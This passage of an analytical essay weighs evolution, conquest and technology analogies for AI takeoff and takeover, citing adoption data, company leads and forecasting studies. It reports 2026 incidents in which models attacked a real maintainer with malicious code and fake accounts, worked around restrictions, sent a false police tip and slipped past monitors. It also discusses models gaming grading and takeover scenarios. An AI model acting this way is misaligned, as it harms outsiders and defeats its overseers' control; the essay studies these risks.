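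The October report and the interview may both be right, because AI could have contributed a good deal to several models without measurably speeding up the company's overall progress. The report deserves more weight because it contains figures and because Kavukcuoglu had good commercial reasons to sound optimistic. But it covers work only up to September, and some of the models he discussed came out later.

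Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested a skill more central to research, choosing what to try next. They gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 24 experts and to AI models. Both groups designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. The models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. At that pace, they would have passed the best experts only three or four months before reaching Opus 5.5's level.

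This matters because Google DeepMind considers people essential for choosing directions and designing experiments. If models are now better at that too, the company's next report might show a speed-up. But eight small problems may not resemble the decisions behind a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, where researchers cannot test every idea and may not learn for months whether they were right. Doubling the value of each experiment also doesn't double progress if chips, data or training time limit it.

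In a survey by the consultancy Gladstone AI, published in October, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin in 3 to 12 months. If they are right, it will be measurable by the end of 2027.

### How fast technologies spread

Technologies now reach new countries much faster than they used to. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri later estimated average lags of about 120 years for steamships, about 50 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 7 or 8 for the internet.

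These lags cover only the time until a country starts to use a technology, so a country with a few thousand telephones counts as having adopted the telephone even though few of its people can rely on one. Comin and Mestieri also measured how intensively each country used a technology after adopting it. They found that poor countries were catching up with rich ones in how soon they started using technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

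AI has almost no lag of the first kind, and more than a billion people now use it. Data on how intensively they use it are harder to find. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed working-age Americans in August 2025 and found that 55 percent had used generative AI, up from 45 percent a year earlier. But workers were using it for only 5.7 percent of all working hours.

Surveys of firms can differ even more. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 percent of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI for something, but only about a third had begun to extend it across the organization. The US Census Bureau asked a representative sample of firms, most of them small, whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Fewer than 4 percent said yes in September 2023, and about 9 percent did in mid-2025. McKinsey's question was easier to answer yes to, and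 its respondents came from larger organizations.

All these figures are more than a year old, so use is probably higher now. They still show why both sides can find support. Judged by its number of users, AI is spreading faster than the internet did, but the amount of work that depends on it looks more like the early years of factory electrification. IMF (2025) takes the second view in a feature comparing AI with steam, electricity and computing, whose full economic effects took a long time to appear.

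A useful way to test how much people depend on a technology is to ask what would happen if it stopped working for a week. Most occasional chatbot users would manage without AI, but the leading AI companies would find it much harder because AI writes most of their code. AI has therefore spread most deeply into AI development, where it could have the largest effect on takeoff.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about its limits irrelevant. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply from 2026, largely accepts that the labor market may change slowly until 2035 but still considers superintelligent AI a danger unlike any earlier technology. Both replies give much less weight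 to how fast offices adopt chatbots than to what happens inside a few companies.

In a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kokotajlo, Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology as long as it falls short of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to do very well on most existing tests soon but still fail at some everyday tasks. They thought a secret burst of AI self-improvement would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

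The remaining dispute is narrower than their titles suggest. Much of it is about when strong AGI will arrive, and whether AI can get there without first learning from years of use in the wider economy. Surveys of adoption are little help with the first question, but they could help with the second if AI kept improving quickly at jobs where hardly anyone used it.

### How long leaders stay ahead

Bostrom compared past races for important military and space technologies in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The table gives the dates for four of them.

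| Technology | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Britain, 1952 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | China, 2003 |

The leader was between three weeks and four years ahead of its closest rival. The hydrogen bomb is a borderline case, because the Soviet device of 1953 was much weaker than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until 1955. Other countries were much further behind. China, for example, sent a person into space 42 years after the Soviet Union did. A technology can therefore be out of reach for nearly every country even when no single country controls it.

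Bostrom asked whether such leads would be long enough for one AI project to finish its takeoff before the next began. If a takeoff lasts days, even a lead of a few weeks would be enough. If it lasts decades, several projects would probably be taking off at once. If it lasts months or years, either could happen.

The atomic bomb shows that a large jump in technology does not always lead to a takeover. The United States had a weapon thousands of years ahead of the trend and was the only country with one for four years, yet it did not gain lasting control of the world. It had few bombs at first and would have had to deliver them by bomber. Its leaders also did not want another world war, and spies helped the Soviet Union catch up. An AI with a similar lead might be able to copy itself faster than the United States could build bombs, and it might not share American leaders' reluctance to go to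 war.

In AI, the leading companies have changed places within months. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of regaining the lead. By November, the Gemini 4 models had brought it back among the leaders. Google had its own chips and data centers and an enormous budget, so its recovery doesn't show that a smaller company could do the same.

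Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have generally been less than two years behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models had trailed by 5 to 22 months. A year later, it put the average gap at about three months. In December 2026, the best open-weight models came from China and were still some months behind.

A few months can be a large gap when AI is improving this quickly. If scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose in the steady way described above, a model three months behind would score about 10 percent when the leader reached 50 percent. The leader would be doing five times as well on the test, even though a three-month gap suggests close competition.

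The gap between publicly available models may also understate the real gap. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe that these models can be safely released, and some are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If the companies did so, rivals could no longer study the best models or train their own on those models' answers. The companies could still use them for research, so their lead might grow while the public had less information about it.

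For now, two companies apparently have such models, which makes it harder for either to dominate alone. But the history in Bostrom's table suggests that two leaders can stay far ahead of everyone else for a long time. If that happened with AI, the future would be much more concentrated than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even without a takeover.

### Slow spread and shared power

Even a technology that spreads over decades may not distribute power widely. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* bases this argument on the two largest technological revolutions, farming and industry. Both made later generations richer, but the essay argues that they did immense harm in the meantime, some of it lasting for generations.

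The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in early industrial Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Most of the gains went to people who owned businesses and equipment. Workers eventually got higher wages and the vote, but someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before either happened.

Industry also changed the balance of power between countries. The historian Daniel Headrick estimates that Europeans occupied or controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and more than 84 percent in 1914. Over that period they acquired steamships, quinine and fast-firing guns, while most of Africa and Asia had too few factories to make their own. The technology and conquest analogies therefore partly overlap, because slow diffusion gave the early industrial countries a century to conquer those that industrialized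 later.

This weakens the usual argument that a slow takeoff would lead to shared power. Diffusion spreads power only if those behind can catch up before the leaders use their advantage. Japan caught up in time, but most countries did not. Similarly, Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the growing gap between rich and poor countries in the twentieth century to differences in how intensively countries used technologies that had already reached them.

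AI could be shared more widely than earlier technologies were. A teacher in a poor country can use the same chatbot as a banker in New York, whereas people in different countries could not share a steel mill in this way. But the company that runs the chatbot can withdraw it, and the teacher has no say in how it works. Open-weight models give people more control if they have the computers to run them.

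### Measurements that could tell the analogies apart

The strongest evidence for the evolution analogy would be a model years ahead of the trend on many unrelated tasks, without a matching increase in the computing power used to train it. One test is not enough, because developers can prepare for it. An index like Google DeepMind's is better, especially if the company also reports how much progress it gets from a given amount of computing power. If the index rose several times as fast as usual for a year while spending stayed level, the rise would be hard to attribute to ordinary investment.

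The conquest analogy would fit better if one company's models were only slightly better than its rivals' but its share of the world's computing power or its influence over governments grew rapidly, because a modest lead would then be turning into control. A company that kept a widening private lead while relying on officials and other firms to act on its models' advice would also be more like Cortés with his allies than like an early human.

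Narayanan and Kapoor use the technology analogy to predict that AI's share of working hours, and the output that depends on it, will rise over decades even if test scores keep jumping. Hanson uses it to predict that growth in world output will speed up within a few years, with many countries and firms taking part. Both predictions require followers to stay close to the leaders, so researchers should measure the followers' lag in ability and computing power as well as in months.

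Economists can survey workers, and independent testers can compare public models, but only the companies know how far ahead their unreleased models are. Outsiders learn about that gap mostly from employees who talk to reporters.

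## Whether AI is a tool or a party with its own aims

Even if outsiders knew exactly how far ahead one company's AI was, they wouldn't know whether the company or the AI would gain from the lead. The three analogies suggest different answers, mostly because they differ on whether AI has its own aims, an assumption that people who use them seldom state. Early humans and conquistadors pursued their own aims, such as food, land and gold, while electricity had none, so factory owners never had to wonder whether their motors' aims differed from theirs.

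A tool serves the aims of whoever uses it, whereas a party acts on its own aims. An AI would count as a party if it kept steering events toward a result that nobody had asked for, even if it wasn't conscious.

If AI remains a tool, it can concentrate power only in the people who command it, though that concentration could be extreme. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and obedient AI could replace many of them. But ordinary remedies would still make sense, such as laws on what owners may do, or rivals with their own AI. If AI is a party with its own aims, its owners can lose power along with everyone else, and spreading AI among more companies may only create more parties that could take control.

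People may also disagree about who should command a tool. *AI is Not Normal Technology* recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for assurances that this would not include autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Both sides in the case were arguing about which humans should control the AI.

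Some systems would be hard to classify as either a tool or a party with its own aims. Suppose a government orders an AI to weaken an enemy's ability to attack, and the AI cuts off power to hospitals as well as missile bases. The AI has no aim of its own, but it has done something the government didn't want and may be unable to undo.

### Control as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should stay in control of AI, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs. In passages that *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, they argue that a system has to prove reliable in less important work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, and that one that misread orders or lacked common sense would fail at that stage. They also think badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth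 paying for.

A deceptive AI might pass those early trials and misbehave only once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They consider the problem important but call it "a mere engineering problem".

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people worry too much about intelligence. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans get mostly from technology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help, since people can use AI as one more tool.

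*AI is Not Normal Technology* compares this with the history of chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer. He maintained until at least 2017 that these teams could beat the strongest computer playing alone, although the human partner was no longer any help by about 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the result in chess to computers' speed. They expect people to stay near the best possible performance in fields where chance matters more, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction still holds, but barely. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. If people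 eventually add nothing to an AI's judgment, they may still be able to switch it off but will have trouble telling when they should.

The critique also argues that people are unlikely to wait for proof that AI is reliable before using it. Armed forces already use AI, and many people let it answer their messages. Companies racing one another may decide that fixing a fault would take too long.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for faults that show up in small jobs, but early trials reveal much less about an AI that behaves well whenever misbehaving would gain it nothing. Calling deception an engineering problem also doesn't show that engineers will solve it in time, since some engineering problems, such as commercial fusion power, have remained unsolved since the 1950s.

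Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already fixed, and better measurements settled the question. According to the critique, AI is more like nuclear war, whose probability depends on choices that people have yet to make. Both comparisons seem partly right. Better measurement might reveal whether a particular model has hidden aims, but people can still decide how much power to give it.

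### Owners who notice, and laws that hold

Hanson treats AIs as workers or as machines depending on the context, and doesn't assume they will stay tools. He points out that economists built much of their theory around imaginary agents who always make the best possible move. He thinks the companies that make AIs and their customers roughly choose the AIs' values, and keep testing those values by trying the systems in unusual situations.

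He thinks a sudden takeover would require several unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a far faster way to improve itself, one that worked across a wide range of tasks. It would also have to turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals would have to change radically. Its owners, who test and monitor it heavily because it is profitable and powerful, would have to miss all this. He therefore still puts the probability well below 1 percent.

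If each of these five things had a 40 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 1 percent. But they may not be independent. An AI that improves itself very quickly, for example, might well change its goals and outpace its owners' tests at the same time. If the first of the five has a 40 percent chance and makes each of the others 80 percent likely, the chance of all five is about 16 percent.

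Hanson also considers an AI revolt. In a mild one, AIs would take ownership of themselves and leave other property alone. Since companies can copy AIs cheaply, competition would keep an AI's wages close to the cost of running it, so an AI would gain little by owning itself. People would keep the land and businesses that Hanson expects to support them.

That argument works only if something protects the land and businesses. Laws restrain even very capable people because the rest of society is stronger than any one of them and will help enforce the rules. If AIs did most of the work of police, soldiers and judges, the law would protect people only as long as those AIs wanted to enforce it or had no choice.

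Kokotajlo doubts that rivalry among AIs would protect people either. In an online discussion of Hanson's views, he imagined a Native American who expects his people to benefit from whatever keeps the peace among Europeans, by registering as a nation, signing treaties and relying on the balance of power. Kokotajlo called this hope disastrously wrong. European states were rivals, but they often left their local allies out of the deals they made with each other.

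He gave two reasons why AIs might do the same. As AIs improve, people would become less useful as allies, so each AI would prefer to join with other AIs. An AI would also give up less by winning people's support with false promises than with real concessions.

Another participant saw no reason why AIs would naturally unite against people. Kokotajlo had compared humanity to horses, which lost out to humans because the horses could not coordinate. The participant replied that horses had not built humans or raised them in a horse society where each human served a particular horse, whereas AIs would start out with human owners and a place in human institutions.

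Kokotajlo replied with a story about Atlantis, an island with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs too high for an invader to climb. European traders arrive in 1500, and the Atlanteans hire them as craftsmen and servants. The Atlanteans may use European inventions but refuse to learn how they work, much as people might be unable to follow research done by AI. By 1800, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Although the change was gradual and the Atlanteans chose the original terms, Kokotajlo finds it very implausible that they would still be in charge.

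The story is persuasive about who would end up with power, but less so about what would happen to the Atlanteans. Rivalry between stronger powers has sometimes protected weaker countries. Siam (now Thailand) gave up territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France each liked having a buffer between their colonies.

### When trade is worth more than taking

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), Grace disputed the argument that an AI far more intelligent than humans would no more trade with them than humans trade with ants. She pointed out that ants could do many useful things for people, such as cleaning places nobody can reach or staying out of the kitchen, but people don't trade with them because nobody can explain the terms to them. Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

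A stronger party can gain by trading with a much weaker one. Suppose an AI can do everything better than a person but is busy with research worth far more than routine repairs. It gains by paying the person to do the repairs, because that leaves it more time for research.

However, an AI might gain more by taking what a person owns than by trading with them. Say the person's work is worth $50 a day to the AI, while the land and energy that keep the person alive could run computers worth $500 a day. The AI could then gain up to $50 by trading and $500 by taking. Grace's argument removes one reason to think AIs would ignore people, but whether they would trade fairly depends on their aims and on what stops them from taking. Tlaxcala had plenty to offer Spain but could not make Spanish officials honor their agreement.

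### What AI systems did in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that normally limit hacking. It attacked a real software project unrelated to the test, submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

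Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation and told Mythos 5 more and more clearly that the maintainer was a real person. When they asked it directly, it increasingly agreed that an attack would do harm and would go beyond the test, but when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked as often as before. In three of 25 runs it did so even though its notes contained an explicit instruction not to.

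The model often justified its actions by writing that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported that conclusion. They suspect that training had favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

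As AISI describes it, the attack was a means to finish a job that people had assigned. Cortés also went far beyond his orders from the governor of Cuba, which were to explore and trade, but he did so to win land and gold for himself. The incident shows that an AI can ignore limits it has apparently understood, but not that the AI had any aim beyond the task.

In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed its models' attacks on real targets to faulty test settings rather than "misaligned goals". It later walked back the letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices had partly enabled the behavior in the July incident, but that the severity exceeded what it had expected. The settings explain how the model could reach a real person, but not why it attacked one.

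Other models behaved similarly. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes tried to attack outsiders. When Mythos 5 and two of the others held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm they might do, so more capable models might hold back less often. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Researchers could not tell whether better training or this suspicion explained the improvement.

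Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes a milder pattern. Claude models had submitted real forms, worked around restrictions on data and avoided limits on their own tools. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of this as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. In one case a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, apparently as example content for a practice task and not to deceive them.

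These cases also test Hanson's claim that owners would notice. Anthropic found the false tip 72 days after the model sent it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found another incident, from January 2026, only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. It searched hard and published what it found, but it noticed these incidents months late. Hanson was writing about radical changes in an AI's goals, which should be easier to notice than a single false tip. However, Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its automated monitor would probably have missed one of the serious incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

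### Safety that rests on limited ability

Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training meant to give models good aims. They judged Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the company's claims against its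 raw data.

The review is little reassurance to someone who thinks AI might be a party rather than a tool. A weak party, much like a tool, is safe because it can't take power, even if it has its own aims. The difference would start to matter as the AI's abilities grew.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was probably much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work. Google DeepMind, by contrast, found in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research. If AI's limited abilities would have kept people safe for four years at Anthropic's old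 pace, they will do so for only two at the new one.

In the same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk from AI-run research was still low in July. It added that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A gradualist's warning

Someone can expect gradual AI progress and still worry about takeover, though people who expect gradual progress are sometimes more relaxed about it. Christiano has argued for a slow takeoff since at least 2018. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reported that he told a Toronto audience that month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards AI for high scores instead of for helping people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect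 something similar about Mythos 5.

Gradual progress gives people time to correct the mistakes they can see. But if developers penalize only the misbehavior they catch, they may teach AI to avoid getting caught. Each new model could then seem a little better than the last without having better aims. People would give AI more work and authority because each step would be useful and seem safe. Like the Atlanteans, they might never see an urgent reason to stop.

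Christiano's measure of takeoff might not provide a warning in time. Even if world output started growing tomorrow at a rate that would double it in four years, it would not finish doubling until late 2030, about a year after the end of the period he warned about.

### Telling an AI's own aims from assigned ones

In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. An agent could score high on both while serving only its user's purpose. To find out whether an AI is a party with its own aims, researchers would also need to record whether its actions served the task it had been given.

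Researchers could test whether a rule-breaking model has its own aims by letting it finish its task early by permitted means. If it then stopped breaking rules, it was probably just trying to finish. If it kept seeking access or copying itself after finishing, it would look much more like a party with its own aims. The evidence would be stronger still if a model sought the same unrequested result in many unrelated tasks and did its assigned work worse to get it.

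Researchers could examine Kokotajlo's fear of a coalition by giving AIs from different companies conflicting instructions and a chance to gain by disobeying together. A company could test Hanson's confidence in owners by having one team secretly train an unwanted aim into a model and measuring how long a second team took to find it. If the second team usually succeeded within days, even when the model tried to hide the aim, Hanson's argument would be much stronger.

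Good results would mean little if the models detected that they were being tested. The results would also apply only to the models tested, because aims come from training and developers keep changing how they train. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its assessment's limitations the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Developers would therefore have to repeat the tests on each new model before giving it work in which hidden aims could do serious harm.

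## How well analogies predict

Developers can test only the models they have already built, so people have to reason from something else to forecast what later models will do. Many draw analogies to early humans, conquistadors or electric motors. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether such comparisons can predict anything in June 2008, months before their main debate.

### Resemblance and cause

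In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson gave two reasons, besides the copying of ideas, why the pioneers of each new era of growth had gained less over everyone else than the pioneers of the era before. Fewer generations now pass while the economy doubles, so a head start gives the leaders less time to multiply. Regions also depend on one another more than they used to. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little over the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained much more over outsiders. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next era, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

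In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky explained that he distrusts reasoning by analogy because two things that share one feature need not share any other. A computer chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads on an abacus. It would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. His example of the mistake was a researcher who expects a neural network to become intelligent because the brain is also a large network of simple parts.

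That example looks weaker now, as a later commenter noted under the post. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and they became capable before anyone could explain how. Yudkowsky can reply that they work because of how developers train them, and that most networks resembling brains did nothing impressive. Still, someone who expected neural networks to succeed in 2008 because they resembled brains would have predicted better than someone who waited for a causal explanation.

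Hanson disliked the contrast between deep and superficial features. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he wrote that we need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and color to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask of similar texture and color is a useful comparison only for the second purpose. He claimed that we can use the economics of innovation to identify the features that matter for machine minds, and that the arrival of AI resembles the arrival of farming and industry in those features.

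This puts the question better but doesn't settle it in Hanson's favor, because a leader in AI may be harder to copy than leaders in farming and industry were. A commenter on Hanson's June post pointed out that a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

### Choosing the past cases

Yudkowsky later called it "reference class tennis" when each side in an argument picks the past cases that suit it. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he described a commenter who dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by grouping it with other, supposedly false, beliefs in a coming new world. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a reference class, he would group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. Whatever happens with AI, somebody will be able to say afterward that it obviously resembled one of these classes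 and not the others.

The estimated chance of a takeover depends heavily on which past cases we use. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the event happened. If we count both of Yudkowsky's precedents as takeovers, the chance of another is 75 percent. If we use farming and industry instead, and count neither as a takeover by a single group, it is 25 percent. With fifty ordinary technologies and no takeovers, it is about 2 percent. The rule assumes that the new case is like the old ones, and people disagree about whether advanced AI is like any of these.

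Yudkowsky illustrated the kind of problem that does suit the outside view with a study of Japanese students, who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had usually finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too. A student's plans for the next essay add little to that record. Yudkowsky compared predicting the next essay to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He thought self-improving AI differed far too much from farming for anyone to predict one from the other with the same confidence.

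Hanson replied that he had never treated one projection as final and had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He suggested that each side look at the track record of the concepts it relied on. This would be a fair test, but Yudkowsky's weak inside view is no easier to score than Hanson's growth eras, because loose predictions about unprecedented events rarely come with dates or probabilities.

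### A bomb that growth trends cannot describe

Liron Shapira, who shares most of Yudkowsky's worries, raised a related objection in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* in 2023. Hanson had written that the next economic transition would probably last about a decade, which would give companies plenty of time to notice problems with their AI. Shapira asked readers to predict whether everyone on Earth would die if the United States accidentally dropped a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York.

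We would answer by working out what that much energy does and how the world would cope with losing a region 300 miles wide. The explosion would disrupt the economy in minutes, far faster than any past transition, but that speed has no bearing on whether humanity would survive. Shapira suspected that people know to ignore growth trends here only because they have already thought through what the bomb would do. If so, the trends provide no independent evidence, because we first need a causal model to know whether they apply.

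Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve. He added that an AI's enormous intelligence could not explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it was not yet so intelligent then. Shapira replied that programs able to plan almost anything probably exist and are probably simple, so the path to the first one may be short.

Shapira's bomb example shows that a growth trend can be irrelevant to whether people survive. Hanson's eras describe how quickly output doubles, and he needs separate arguments about competition and property to conclude that people would be safe. But a causal model is more trustworthy when it rests on tests. Physicists can calculate the effects of a 100-megaton bomb because the Soviet Union tested one about half that size in 1961. Nobody has tested a program of the kind Shapira describes, so his reasoning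 about AI deserves much less confidence than his reasoning about the bomb.

### Naming the method

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the phrase "outside view" because it had come to cover too many things. He had heard people use it for reference classes, its original meaning, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or just feeling that an idea sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts therefore gave the other methods undeserved credibility.

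Kokotajlo also quoted someone who thought forecasters had to take the outside view because nobody had ever seen an AI takeoff. He considered this exactly backwards, since it would take a record of many past takeoffs to make the outside view useful.

Kokotajlo proposed that people name the specific method they use. He described an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. By this definition, his argument from the conquistadors is an analogy. Hanson mostly extends a trend, while Narayanan and Kapoor combine an analogy with a causal account of how people adopt technology. AI Impacts' count of sudden jumps in 38 technological trends comes closest to a real reference class, although the researchers set out to find jumps.

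A reviewer later objected that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and that asking people what they mean by it would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his stronger version. For the three analogies, the two policies would have much the same effect, because either would make people state how many cases they have and how they chose them.

### Analogies tested on human conflicts

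Some experimental evidence suggests that analogies can improve forecasts if people use them systematically. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. Some experts gave their judgment. Others listed as many similar past conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator, rather than the expert, then turned these answers into a forecast.

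| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. The structured method raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but more than half of the forecasts made with it were still wrong. Green and Armstrong also found that letting experts collaborate did not help. The 60 percent figure may partly reflect who qualified for that group, since people who had lived through a similar conflict probably knew more about such conflicts in general.

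These results carry over to AI only weakly. The experts were predicting conflicts between people, who have had many similar conflicts before, and they chose among a few possible outcomes. Someone forecasting an AI takeover can easily list two or more analogies, but has no direct experience of Cortés's campaign or of human evolution. It would also be hard to keep the roles separate, because anyone who rates how similar AI is to early humans already knows which forecast a high rating would support. Someone who rates evolution at 6 out of 10 and technology at 5 would make a very different forecast from someone who reverses the two ratings, even if they agreed about everything else.

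Suppose an analogy works like a test that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent before hearing about Cortés should then raise it to about 14 percent, since (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.143. Someone who started at 1 percent should go to about 1.5 percent. An equally accurate analogy suggesting the opposite, such as electricity, would cancel the change. Even these increases are probably too large, because 60 percent was the best result in the experiment and came from much closer analogies.

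### Where skeptical and worried forecasters parted

People who disagree about AI risk often start from different precedents, and discussing them at length doesn't seem to help much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. The worried participants were all experts, referred by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the wider effective altruism community. For eight weeks in 2023, both groups read, debated and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

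Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate among skeptics rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Among worried participants it fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to growing public attention to AI risk. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

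The skeptics and the worried participants mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

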